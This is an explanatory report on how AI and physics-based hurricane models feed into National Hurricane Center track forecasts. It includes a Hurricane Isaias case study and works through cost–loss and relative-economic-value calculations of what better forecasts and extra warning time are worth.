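The envelope is the range covered by the tracks of different models. Forecasters use it to describe where their own track lies. In August 2026, for example, the National Hurricane Center placed its forecast for Tropical Storm Iselle, in the eastern Pacific, near the middle of the envelope and closest to HCCA and GDMI. In another Iselle discussion, the center said its confidence was slightly below average because the tracks diverged at longer lead times.

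Ensemble spread is the variation among forecasts from a single modelling system. A narrow spread means that small changes to the system's starting conditions or calculations make little difference to the forecast path, but all the members may still share an error. Two ensembles can each have a narrow spread and still forecast landfall on different stretches of coast, which makes the envelope covering both of them wide.

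HurriLab compared ensembles for Isaias using the fair energy score, and Google DeepMind's did best. Lowry describes the score as combining the error of an ensemble's tracks with the agreement among its members. It also adjusts for the advantage that larger ensembles would otherwise have.

The width of the NHC's forecast cone depends only on lead time and ocean basin. The NHC calculated the 2026 cone from its official forecast errors in 2021–25, so the cone is equally wide whether all the models agree on a storm's track or differ by hundreds of miles. Most of the circles that form the cone are slightly smaller than in 2025.

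| Lead time | Atlantic radius (n mi) | Change from 2025 | Eastern North Pacific radius (n mi) | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 39 | 0 | 37 | −1 |
| 48 h | 62 | −5 | 56 | −3 |
| 72 h | 95 | −5 | 78 | −5 |
| 96 h | 134 | −8 | 106 | −7 |
| 120 h | 200 | −13 | 138 | −8 |

AI models could have contributed only slightly to these reductions, because the NHC used them in operations in only one of the five seasons. The 2030 Atlantic cone will be the first based entirely on seasons with AI guidance. The two-thirds rule also does not account for the size of the remaining third of errors. A few very poor forecasts, including some for Philippe in 2023, make the NHC's mean track errors higher than its median errors at every lead time.

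A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty in a particular storm's track forecast from how much the models disagree. James Goerss, a meteorologist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, published a method for this in 2007. He measured the average distance between the models' forecast positions and the consensus position, then used regression to predict the consensus error from that distance and other information, including the storm's intensity. The result is a circle around the consensus forecast that is larger when the models disagree more. Intensity helps because the tracks of stronger storms are easier to forecast. In the Atlantic, the NHC's track errors are lower for storms that are stronger when the forecast begins, at all lead times out to five days.

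Goerss's approach produces too small a circle if several AI models in a consensus make the same mistake, because their forecasts stay close together. Adding related models to a consensus could therefore make a forecast look more certain without making it more accurate.

The NHC is testing other ways to show uncertainty. According to the blog post *Hurricane season 2026* (2026), the NHC planned an experimental cone for the 2026 season that allows for errors in both the direction and the timing of a storm's movement. The NHC already calculates wind speed probabilities from 1,000 simulated versions of each storm, and Local 10 reports that Google and NOAA are experimenting with using the 1,000-member DeepMind ensemble in that calculation.

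### When forecasters follow an outlier

The average of several models' forecasts can put a storm where none of them does. Suppose that half the models forecast that a hurricane will hit one town, half forecast that it will hit another town 200 n mi away, and one group is right. A forecast halfway between the towns will be wrong by 100 n mi. Choosing one group at random gives the same average error, but the forecast will be wrong by 200 n mi half the time. A forecaster who considers large misses especially harmful would choose the middle.

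If the forecaster has reason to prefer one group, the best position moves towards it. For example, if the eastern group has a 75% chance of being right, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error lies three-quarters of the way from the western group to the eastern one, 50 n mi west of the eastern group. Forecasters weigh such evidence by judgement rather than with this formula, but the formula helps explain why an official track often leans towards a trusted model without matching it.

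When a model disagrees with the consensus, a good average score is a reason to take it seriously, but it may still be less accurate on a particular part of the forecast. During Hurricane Erin in August 2025, Google DeepMind's model had a lower overall track error than the HCCA consensus. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that HCCA better predicted when Erin would turn out to sea. For people on the US East Coast, the timing of that turn mattered more than the average error over the open Atlantic.

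Forecasters can also check whether the atmospheric conditions in a model's forecast make physical sense, but this is harder with AI models. Cangialosi's slides rate them as good for track and intensity but poor for analysing the storm's environment. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, who is uncomfortable when a model gives the right answer and he does not know why. A forecaster who cannot examine the reasons for an AI forecast has to rely more on the model's past accuracy.

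### Why the official forecast moves gradually

Even when forecasters favour a new track, they seldom move the official track all the way to it at once. A shift in the guidance may reflect better observations, or it may disappear six hours later. If the guidance jumps 60 n mi east, a forecaster might move the official track half the distance, 30 n mi. If the guidance stays there, moving half the remaining distance in the next cycle brings the total to 45 n mi. If it swings back, the official track has moved only 30 n mi in the wrong direction.

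Averaging successive forecasts works much like averaging different models in a consensus. It reduces random changes from one run to the next, but it delays the response to a real change. A more accurate model may therefore take several cycles to fully affect the official forecast, and forecasters lose some of the lead time it gained.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) accepts that drawback. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that continuity is one of the main things a human forecaster provides. The adjustments are often small. When the guidance for Iselle shifted modestly left, NHC forecasters moved their track left, to a position between HCCA and the DeepMind mean.

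To see whether this caution makes forecasts worse, Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts' errors with how much the forecasts changed from cycle to cycle, at lead times around 96 and 120 hours over 2023–25. In both the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, the official forecast had lower errors and changed less than HCCA and the US, European and UK global models. The simple consensus was about as accurate as the official forecast in the Atlantic, and as accurate or slightly better in the eastern North Pacific, but it changed more between cycles.

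Forecasters thus made their forecasts more stable with little or no loss of accuracy relative to the older guidance. The comparison did not include GDMI, which had only one season of forecasts. If one model is much more accurate than the rest, forecasters who hold back from following its changes could lose more accuracy than they did when the best guidance was a consensus.

### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias tested these choices in October 2026. It began as a tropical depression in the southwestern Gulf on the afternoon of Tuesday, 6 October. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) forecast that it would become a hurricane on Thursday and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. No coastal watches were in effect yet.

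The models disagreed about both the place and the time of landfall. According to Meszaros, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Lowry reports that the physics-based models generally predicted a weaker, slower storm and the AI models a stronger, faster one. Klos (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, reported that the NHC's initial landfall range covered both locations, extending from New Orleans to Panama City Beach.

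Over the next day, forecasters moved towards the AI models in stages:

| Time (UTC) | Official forecast |
|---|---|
| 7 October, 0900 | The track passes near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday |
| 7 October, 1500 | Forecasters move the track east but keep it west of GDMI and HCCA; they issue coastal watches |
| 8 October, 0300 | Forecasters give GDMI and HCCA more weight; they are now issuing warnings |
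| 8 October, 0900 | The track stays very close to the previous one and still leans towards GDMI and HCCA |

The 0900 position on 7 October comes from Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a page on a site that collects official forecasts. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes the next two forecasts and reports that forecasters issued the watches because the guidance's eastern projections showed a stronger and faster storm. If so, those projections affected the timing of the watches before the official track had moved east to match them.

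The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) explains the last of these forecasts. The forecaster, Philippe Papin, expected a strengthening ridge of high pressure to the east and a trough over Texas to turn Isaias north. He noted that the physics-based models were still farther west than the AI models. He favoured GDMI and HCCA because they had been the NHC's best track guidance that year, but he did not identify a particular fault in the western models.

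The storm's behaviour also fitted the AI forecasts better. Aircraft found hurricane-force winds early on 8 October, and Isaias was still strengthening. Weaker storms tend to follow winds lower in the atmosphere, as NHC forecasters had noted about Iselle, so the physics-based models' westward error may have come partly from predicting too weak a storm, though the discussion does not address this.

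HCCA was also on the eastern side, so GDMI was less of an outlier than a simple comparison of AI and physics models would suggest. The value of that agreement as evidence depends on which models HCCA included by October. If its inputs were still the 11 listed in June, a corrected blend without GDMI had produced a similar forecast, which was strong supporting evidence. If the NHC had added GDMI by then, as it and CIRA were planning, forecasters who relied on both aids were partly counting the same forecast twice.

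Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, at about 0130 UTC on 10 October. A straight line between the positions forecast in Discussion 7 reaches the coast near Gulf Shores, Alabama, at about 0230. The official forecast, released about 40 hours before landfall, therefore placed landfall about an hour too late and roughly 57 n mi too far west. An error of this size is fairly typical at that range, and it put Destin close to the edge of the forecast cone.

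The error mattered much less for the warning. When Papin released the forecast, a hurricane warning was already in effect from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay-Gulf county line in Florida, and Destin was well inside that area. A perfect track forecast could have allowed a shorter warning zone, but it was not needed to warn Destin.

Timing may have mattered more. The NHC times its warnings by when it expects dangerous winds to arrive, so a forecast that followed the late landfall in the physics-based ensembles could have delayed the warning by about a day. The AI models could therefore plausibly have added at most about a day of warning time over those ensembles. The actual gain was probably smaller, because forecasters also had HCCA and would have seen that the storm was moving and strengthening faster than expected.

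Brennan told Meszaros that the NHC's blended intensity forecasts for Isaias were more accurate than Google DeepMind's, even though DeepMind's model had forecast the track best. Papin forecast a peak of 95 kt, near the top of the guidance and close to both HCCA and GDMI, followed by some weakening before landfall. Isaias made landfall with winds of about 90 kt.

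## When a better forecast is worth money

A more accurate forecast saves people money only if it leads them to a better choice. The standard way to calculate the saving is the cost–loss model, in which a user either pays to protect something or risks losing it. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) credits the model to a 1952 paper by the meteorologist J. C. Thompson. Allan Murphy used it in 1977 to compare yes-or-no forecasts with probabilities, and later edited *Economic Value of Weather and Climate Forecasts* (1997) with Richard Katz. In 2000 David Richardson of ECMWF used it to define relative economic value (REV), which developers of AI weather models now report alongside their error scores.

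### The cost–loss model

Suppose a boatyard can haul its boats out of the water for $10,000. If it leaves them afloat and damaging wind arrives, it loses $100,000. Hauling them out prevents the whole loss.

| | Damaging wind | No damaging wind |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Pay C ($10,000) | Pay C ($10,000) |
| Do not protect | Lose L ($100,000) | Pay nothing |

Protecting always costs C. Not protecting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of damaging wind. The yard should therefore protect when pL is greater than C, or

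p > C/L

The cost–loss ratio, C/L, is 0.1 here, so the yard should haul out its boats whenever the probability exceeds 10%. At a probability of 15%, most haul-outs will turn out to be unnecessary, but over many storms they cost less than the damage they prevent.

The same rule limits how many false alarms a user can tolerate. The yard saves $90,000 each time it protects and the wind arrives, and each false alarm costs it $10,000, so it gains from any warning system that produces fewer than nine false alarms per hit. A user with a C/L of 0.5 gains only if the system produces fewer than one false alarm per hit.

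### How to calculate relative economic value

The calculation needs four numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of damaging events that the forecast predicted. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-events for which it predicted damage. The base rate, s, is how often a damaging event happens, and α is the user's C/L.

*MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on rainfall forecasting, adds up a user's expenses from the counts of hits, false alarms and misses. Written with rates instead of counts, and with L set to 1, the average expense per forecast is

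E(forecast) = α[sH + (1 − s)F] + s(1 − H)

The first part is the cost of protecting after every alarm, true or false. The second is the loss from events the forecast missed.

Someone who knows only the base rate has two options: always protect, at an average expense of α, or never protect, at an average expense of s. The cheaper of the two is the baseline. With a perfect forecast the user would protect only before real events, at an average expense of αs. So

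E(base rate) = the smaller of α and s

E(perfect) = αs

REV = [E(base rate) − E(forecast)] / [E(base rate) − E(perfect)]

A perfect forecast has a REV of 1. A REV of zero means the forecast saves the user no more than acting on the base rate alone, and a negative REV means the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

### A worked example

In this example, damaging wind follows 100 of 2,000 forecasts, a base rate of 5%. The old forecasting system has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while the new one has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 7%. The example also includes a factory that would lose $100,000, the same as the boatyard, but must spend $50,000 on a shutdown to prevent the loss, so its C/L is 0.5.

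| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 190 | 133 |
| Boatyard's total expense | $4.70m | $3.23m |
| Boatyard's REV | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Factory's total expense | $15.50m | $12.15m |
| Factory's REV | −1.10 | −0.43 |

With only the base rate, neither business would ever take protective action, and each would lose $10m. A perfect forecast would cut the boatyard's loss to $1m, saving it $9m. The old system saves it $5.3m, or 59% of that, and the new one saves it $6.77m, or 75%. The improvement is worth $1.47m to the boatyard, or $735 per forecast.

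The better forecast is worth nothing to the factory. Acting on the new system would cost less than acting on the old one, but both cost more than the $10m the factory loses by doing nothing, so a sensible manager would ignore both. The factory can afford at most one false alarm per hit, but the old system produces 2.4 and the new one 1.5.

Between these two businesses are users for whom only the new forecasts are worth acting on. A user with a C/L of 0.35 saves money by acting on warnings if there are fewer than about 1.9 false alarms per hit, and only the new system meets that limit. This user ignored the old forecasts, so their REV rises from zero to 0.18.

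### Why value peaks at the base rate

A user whose C/L is far below the base rate would always protect without a forecast, so a forecast can save only some unnecessary precautions. A user with a very high C/L would never protect without one, and needs a very trustworthy alarm before protecting makes sense. A forecast can add the most when C/L equals the base rate, because always protecting and never protecting then cost the same and the base rate doesn't help the user choose. At that point, REV reduces to H − F, which is 0.70 for the old system and 0.83 for the new one.

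Value falls on both sides of the peak. The old system is useful to people with a C/L between about 0.01 and 0.30, and the new one to people with a C/L between about 0.006 and 0.40. The upper limit is the chance of the event when there is an alarm, and the lower limit is the chance when there is none.

For cyclones the base rate is usually tiny. If a town has hurricane-force winds on one day every ten years, the daily base rate is about 0.03%, and the REV of a daily forecast peaks at a C/L of about 0.0003. The boatyard's ratio is more than 300 times higher, so the forecast's value to a yard in that town depends mainly on how many false alarms come with each hit. Evaluating only the forecasts made when a hurricane was already three days from the coast would give a much higher base rate and therefore a different REV, even for the same forecasts. REV figures from studies that define the event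 differently are therefore not comparable.

### Why probabilities serve more users

A yes-or-no forecast has a probability threshold hidden inside it, and whoever issues the forecast has chosen that threshold for everyone. Suppose the old system in the example had issued probabilities:

| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Damaging events that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
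| 12% | 170 | 20 |
| 1% | 1,730 | 20 |

The first two rows together make up the old system's 270 alarms. The boatyard acts on both rows, so its REV is still 0.59. The factory can now act on the 60% forecasts alone. It spends $5m on shutdowns and loses $4m in the other 40 events, for a total of $9m and a REV of 0.20. For the factory, probabilities from the old system are worth more than yes-or-no alarms from the more accurate new system.

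This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. If damaging wind had followed only 40 of those 100 forecasts, the factory would have spent $5m and lost another $6m, more than it would have lost by doing nothing. Murphy (1977) found that reliable probabilities are worth at least as much as yes-or-no forecasts to users with any C/L.

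In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), Almeida, Otero and colleagues measured the difference for ordinary weather. They turned a single-forecast AI model into an ensemble by adding random variation, then calculated the REV of both versions for unusually high and low values of variables such as temperature and wind. At ten days, the highest REV was 0.07 for the single forecast and 0.32 for the ensemble. Some of the gain came from better accuracy, because the extra training also reduced the error of the average forecast by 11%.

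The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It measures a forecast's value exactly if all users have the same L and their cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their average expense then equals half the Brier score times L, plus an amount that no forecast can change. Real users' ratios are not spread so evenly. A forecast can improve its Brier score by distinguishing more accurately between cases with probabilities from 60% to 80%, but this would not help a coast where everyone acts at 10%.

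### The NHC's wind speed probabilities

The NHC already issues forecasts of this kind. With each full forecast, it publishes the chance that sustained winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 kt will reach particular places over the next five days. A computer program creates 1,000 versions of the storm by adding errors, drawn from the NHC's errors in recent years, to the official track and intensity. It then counts how many versions bring the wind to each place. The program uses Goerss's method to spread the tracks out more when the models disagree. For each place and period, the NHC gives the chance that the wind will start during that period and the cumulative chance that it will have arrived by the end.

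The cumulative probability accounts for how far the storm's winds extend, unlike the forecast cone, and the boatyard can compare this probability directly with its own C/L.

A simplified calculation shows how these probabilities depend on track error. Assume that a storm remains a hurricane, that its hurricane-force winds extend 30 n mi to either side of the centre, and that track errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction. For a town directly on the forecast track, the 2026 Atlantic cone then implies the following chances of hurricane-force wind:

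| Time before the storm's forecast arrival | Cone radius | Chance of hurricane-force wind |
|---|---|---|
| 120 h | 200 n mi | 18% |
| 72 h | 95 n mi | 36% |
| 48 h | 62 n mi | 53% |
| 24 h | 39 n mi | 75% |

The NHC's real figures also allow for errors in intensity and size, which this calculation leaves out.

If the official three-day track errors fell by 18%, which was GDMI's advantage in the Atlantic in 2025, the chance would rise from 36% to 43% for the town on the track and fall from 12% to 8% for a town 100 n mi to one side. A boatyard in the second town, with its threshold of 10%, would no longer haul out its boats and would usually save $10,000. The same yard in the town on the track would haul them out with either forecast, so the better forecast would be worth nothing to it on that occasion. Someone in that town with a C/L of 0.4 would protect only with the better forecast. Better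 track forecasts are worth money to people whose thresholds lie between the old probability and the new one.

### What AI ensembles add

Price and colleagues calculated the REV of GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier AI model, for cyclones in 2019. The event was a cyclone's centre being at a given place and time, and the forecast probability was the share of the 50 ensemble members that put one there. For a user who would lose 100 times as much from an unprepared strike as they would spend on planning an evacuation or stockpiling supplies (a C/L of 0.01), GenCast's REV was higher than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS) by 11% at one day, 38% at three days and 106% at five days. GenCast also did better at other cost–loss ratios, at lead times up to seven days.

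The 106% increase in REV may not be worth much more money than the 11% increase. A rise from 0.10 to 0.21 is about 106%, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.89 is about 11%, but both save the user similar amounts. Forecasts usually lose value with lead time, so large percentage increases at five days partly reflect a low starting point. The C/L of 0.01 is an illustration, not an estimate of what evacuations cost.

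There are two other reasons for caution. Price and colleagues judged each model against storm tracks taken from its own type of weather analysis, so GenCast and ENS were scored against slightly different tracks. The position of a cyclone's centre is also a poor guide to damage, which depends on how far the strong winds reach.

The evaluation of WeatherNext Cyclones addresses both problems. Alet and colleagues used the observed storm records as the truth for every model. They calculated REV for the track and for winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 kt, at three, five, seven and ten days and for cost–loss ratios from 0.001 to 1. They report that WeatherNext Cyclones had significantly higher REV than ENS for the cumulative probabilities of all four events, and significantly higher REV than GenCast for the track, the only one GenCast can predict.

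This improvement does not extend to every user at every lead time. Alet and colleagues call the added value over ENS substantial "on many lead times", and they tested its statistical significance separately for each C/L. Four events, four lead times, and both cumulative and single-moment probabilities make 32 sets of comparisons, so a few differences would pass a 5% test by chance. The evidence is probably weakest for hurricane-force winds at long range. Those winds cover a much smaller area than 34 kt winds, so there are fewer strikes to count, and the seven- and ten-day results use only half of the daily forecasts because ENS does not run that far in the other half.

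These REV results also partly address a referee's concern that the track and intensity comparisons favoured models that miss many storms. As the developers replied in the *Peer Review File*, the REV calculation includes every storm and every forecast, so each missed event counts against a model.

The track probabilities from WeatherNext Cyclones were also better calibrated than those from ENS and GenCast, and its wind probabilities were better calibrated than those from ENS. This matters to a boatyard that treats a 10% forecast as a true 10% chance.

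Larger ensembles mainly help users with very low cost–loss ratios. A user with a ratio of 0.001 should act on any probability above 0.1%, but the smallest nonzero probability a 50-member ensemble can show is 2%, and it often misses such unlikely strikes altogether. In the evaluation, 1,000 members gave this user more value seven days ahead than 50 members did five days ahead. The larger run takes about 20 minutes on 256 of Google's AI processors.

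The extra ensemble members matter less to a user who acts when the forecast probability reaches 20%. If the true chance is 20%, random sampling typically puts a 50-member estimate off by about 6 percentage points and a 1,000-member estimate off by about 1 point. The smaller error can change the decision only when the probability is close to the threshold.

Both evaluations used ENS as the baseline. Neither tested against the NHC's wind speed probabilities, which is the comparison that matters most to Americans because people on the US coast already have those forecasts. REV measures savings relative to knowing only the base rate, but anyone with a hurricane two days offshore knows more than that. The boatyard's gain from a new system is the new system's REV minus the REV of the forecast the yard uses now.

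### What the model leaves out

The cost–loss model has one action, two outcomes and fixed prices. Some of its simplifications are easy to correct. If shutters prevent only 60% of a $100,000 loss, L should be $60,000, and a $10,000 cost gives a probability threshold of 17% instead of 10%.

Risk aversion is harder to account for because it differs from person to person. Suppose a household with $250,000 could spend $20,000 to avoid losing $200,000. Its C/L is 0.1, but losing most of its wealth would hurt far more than ten times as much as spending the $20,000. If the benefit of wealth grows with its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, the household should protect at any probability above about 5%. A large company facing the same choice could absorb the loss, so it should wait until the probability reaches 10%. A REV calculated for a C/L of 0.1 therefore describes the company better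 than the household.

Losses also grow with the wind, but a single threshold at 64 kt treats a weak hurricane and a catastrophic one as the same event. A 10% chance of a $100,000 loss justifies spending up to $10,000 to prevent it, while a 5% chance of a $1m loss justifies up to $50,000. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem. For every available action, the user weighs the result in each possible outcome by the forecast probability, then picks the action with the best average. The cost–loss model is the simplest case. Rauba and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Salient, add that damage often depends on peak gusts rather than average wind, so an accurate forecast of sustained wind may not describe what matters to the user.

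A larger gap is timing, because REV treats every forecast as a separate decision with its own payment. But a boatyard that hauls out its boats on Monday does not pay again on Tuesday, and it could have waited for a better forecast. REV also counts the harm of a false alarm as only C. If people who evacuate for nothing are less willing to leave next time, the harm is greater than C.

Finally, REV calculations usually assume that users know the best threshold. Following Richardson, Alet and colleagues tried every possible threshold after the event and reported the highest REV for each C/L; *MW-Nowcast* does the same for rain. Suppose an ensemble doubles every probability, giving 20% when the true chance is 10%. A user with a C/L of 0.15 who took the forecast at face value would protect at 20% and lose money on average. The calculation instead gives that user a threshold of 30%, where the true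 chance is 15%, so the ensemble scores as well as a calibrated one. Since the user can also choose to protect always or never, even a useless forecast cannot score below zero.

Price and colleagues therefore call REV a measure of potential value. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they do not observe what users gain or lose. The formula assumes that the boatyard in the example hauls out its boats at a 10% probability, but a real yard may wait until the probability reaches 40% or until its neighbours act.

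## What extra hours of warning make possible

A boatyard with one crane and 200 boats has to start lifting them long before the wind arrives, even if a better forecast is due the next morning. Most protective actions have a similar deadline, and a more accurate forecast can change the action only if it reaches the user before then.

### Protective actions and their deadlines

The table lists the main actions on a US coast, with typical starting times and examples of what they cost.

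| Action | When it has to start | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|
| General evacuation | 48–72 h before the storm | $1m–$50m for North Carolina's ocean counties |
| Hospital evacuation | Usually before the general evacuation | About $9.5m for a hospital in Savannah, Georgia |
| Evacuating military bases | In stages, as the threat grows | $30m–$50m for Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina |
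| Moving ships out of port | 24–72 h before gale-force winds | Fuel and lost working time |
| Shutting offshore oil and gas platforms | About 48 h before the storm, sometimes earlier | Lost production |
| Bringing in power repair crews | 1–5 days before the storm | Up to tens of millions of dollars a day for a large utility |
| Boarding up | In time to finish before 34 kt winds | Materials and labour |

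The evacuation times come from *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020), a study of decisions before tropical storms. Hospitals usually start earlier because their patients need ambulances and beds elsewhere. The Savannah hospital would bear its $9.5m cost, which includes lost revenue, before the first tropical-storm-force winds arrived.

The US Coast Guard tightens port restrictions about 72, 48, 24 and 12 hours before it expects gale-force winds, and large ships normally have to leave before the port closes at the last step. Offshore operators must secure their wells and fly crews ashore while helicopters can still operate. Economists studying those decisions have concentrated on the 48-hour forecast, though some drilling rigs need more warning than that.

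The figure for the Marine Corps bases comes from Taylor (2007), *Eastern North Carolina Marine Corps Forces and Installations High Intensity Hurricane Evacuation*. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (FIU News, 2026) reports an estimate by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson that forecasts save smaller military bases about $200,000 per storm and larger ones more than $70m, counting injuries and evacuation costs as well as damage. Their baseline is a forecast with no skill, so the estimate includes the value of everything forecasters have achieved so far, and an AI model can add only an incremental saving.

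For an evacuation, the deadline depends on clearance time, the time needed to move everyone at risk out of the zone. It includes the hours people spend packing, collecting relatives and arranging somewhere to stay, as well as the drive. Authorities need to allow about 24 hours after an evacuation order for people to get ready and leave. The latest safe moment for the order is

order deadline = arrival of 34 kt winds − clearance time

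If those winds will reach a county at 6 pm on Friday and its clearance time is 48 hours, the order has to go out by 6 pm on Wednesday. The NHC would issue a hurricane watch at about that time and a hurricane warning on Thursday morning, 12 hours after that deadline.

The official who gives the order relies on a forecast for much more than 48 hours ahead. On the NHC's six-hourly schedule, the latest forecast is always three to nine hours old. The winds also arrive before the storm's centre, by 12.5 hours if they extend 150 n mi ahead of a storm moving at 12 kt. The order therefore depends on a landfall forecast with a lead time of about 64 to 70 hours, or about 88 to 94 hours for a county with a clearance time of 72 hours.

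In 2025, GDMI's average Atlantic track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at 72 hours, but only 2% lower at 96 hours. On those averages, the county that needs 48 hours could have gained from the better model, but the county that needs 72 hours would have gained almost nothing, because most of the improvement came in forecasts issued after its deadline.

Evacuation orders also depend on storm surge, which is harder to forecast early because it varies with the storm's track, size and strength, and with the shape of the coast. Researchers who interviewed emergency managers and broadcasters in three coastal states recommended better ways to communicate surge risk more than 48 hours ahead.

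Some storms form too late for the places that need the most warning. The NHC issued its first advisory on Isaias on the afternoon of October 6, 2026, little more than three days before the storm came ashore in Florida, and the first coastal watches about 58 hours before landfall. A place that needed 72 hours to prepare before the winds arrived would have had to start before the storm formed.

### An earlier warning or a shorter stretch of coast

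Better track forecasts let officials act earlier with no more false alarms than before, or act at the usual time over a shorter stretch of coast. In 2010 the NHC chose to act earlier, issuing hurricane watches 48 hours ahead instead of 36 and warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24. Masters attributed the change to track forecasts, which had improved by more than 50% in 20 years (*NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times*, 2010).

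A simple calculation shows what the alternative offers. Suppose that the coast is straight and that possible landfall positions follow a bell curve around the forecast, with a spread (standard deviation) of 50 n mi. To cover 90% of them, an official has to include 1.645 spreads on each side:

2 × 1.645 × 50 ≈ 164 n mi

If better guidance cuts the spread to 40 n mi, the official can get the same coverage with a zone of 132 n mi instead of 164 n mi, a reduction of 32 n mi (37 miles). Alternatively, if the spread grows by 1 n mi for each extra hour of lead time, the better guidance has a spread of 50 n mi ten hours further ahead, so the official could keep the 164 n mi zone and act ten hours sooner. The official could also take part of each gain, but not both in full.

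The area under warning shrinks proportionally less than the track error, because dangerous winds reach well beyond the centre. If hurricane-force winds extend 30 n mi to each side, a 20% cut in track error shortens the warning area from 224 to 192 n mi, or by about a seventh. Evacuation zones also follow county lines and low ground, so a shorter warning area saves evacuation costs only if a whole zone is left out of the evacuation order.

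The savings from the shorter landfall zone depend on what it costs to evacuate a mile of coast. For many years the usual figure was $1m, which would put the savings at $37m. Whitehead (2003), in *One Million Dollars per Mile?*, reached a much lower figure using a survey of North Carolina residents who had experienced Hurricane Bonnie in 1998. Whitehead predicted how many households would leave in different storms and estimated what leaving would cost them. The total for the state's ocean counties ranged from about $1m to $50m, depending on the storm's intensity and the evacuation policy. North Carolina has about 300 miles of ocean coast, so even $50m is only about $170,000 a mile. At that rate, the shorter zone would save about $6m.

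Most people who fled Bonnie stayed with friends or relatives and spent an average of $123, while those who went to hotels spent $381. WBHM's *1 reason people don't evacuate for hurricanes?* reports the economist Pallab Mozumder's findings that a household typically paid $350 to $550 (in today's dollars) to evacuate 20 years ago, and $1,500 to $3,000 in recent storms such as Harvey. If that rise is typical, evacuating a mile of coast now costs several times Whitehead's figure.

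Reducing the area warned has produced larger estimated savings for tornadoes. The US National Weather Service used to warn whole counties, and between 1996 and 2004 people spent an average of 234 million hours a year under those warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values that time at $2.7bn a year. In 2007 the service began drawing warnings around the storm itself, which was projected to cut the area warned by 70–75% and save $1.9bn a year. Many people carry on as normal during a tornado warning, so the hours spent under one are only a rough guide to its cost. Hurricane warning areas cannot shrink nearly as much, but each warning causes far more disruption.

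### The value of waiting

The usual cost–loss model offers a choice between protecting and not protecting. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr replaced this with a choice between protecting and waiting. Anyone who waits can decide again when the next forecast arrives, and this changes how much a better forecast is worth.

Suppose that a hurricane has a 30% chance of striking a town. A strike would cause a loss of 100 if the town did nothing. Protective action costs 20 and, if the town starts now, prevents 80% of the loss. In 12 hours, a new forecast will either raise the strike probability to 75%, which has a 40% chance of happening, or rule out a strike.

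Doing nothing has an expected expense of 30. Acting now has an expected expense of 20 + (0.3 × 20) = 26, so the ordinary cost–loss rule favours acting. If the town waits, it pays for protection only if the threat grows, and its expected expense is

0.4 × (20 + 0.75 × the loss that late action fails to prevent)

If late action still prevents half the loss, this comes to 0.4 × (20 + 37.5) = 23. The town should wait, even though the strike probability is already high enough to justify acting.

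Suppose a better model supplies the later forecast today. The town can act in time to prevent 80% of the loss, and it acts only if the strike probability is 75%. Its expected expense falls to 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14. The saving depends on how much of the loss the town could still have prevented if it had waited.

| Loss prevented by late action | Expense if the town acts now | Expense if it waits | Expense with the later forecast now | Saving from the better forecast |
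|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50% | 26 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 30% | 26 | 29 | 14 | 12 |

The better forecast is worth nothing if the action works equally well 12 hours later, because the town could have waited for the same information. In this example, it is worth most when late action prevents less than 40% of the loss, which is too little to justify waiting. A household that can put up its shutters in three hours is close to the top row, while a hospital with hundreds of patients to move is closer to the bottom.

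The 12-hour gain in the example is slightly larger than GDMI's nine-hour lead over the official three-day Atlantic forecast in 2025.

*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) estimated how valuable waiting would be for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) describes the method in detail. Regnier and Harr divided the Atlantic into cells measuring one degree of latitude by one of longitude. From the tracks of 538 storms between 1950 and 2002, they calculated how often a storm in each cell moved to each of the others within six hours. These frequencies gave them the probability that a storm in any position would eventually strike the target, and how that probability might change.

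Preparing was assumed to cost 10% of the avoidable loss if it began by a deadline. After that, the cost rose until it equalled the whole loss when the storm arrived. Every six hours, the decision maker compared the cost of preparing now with the expected cost of waiting, allowing for all the later chances to act.

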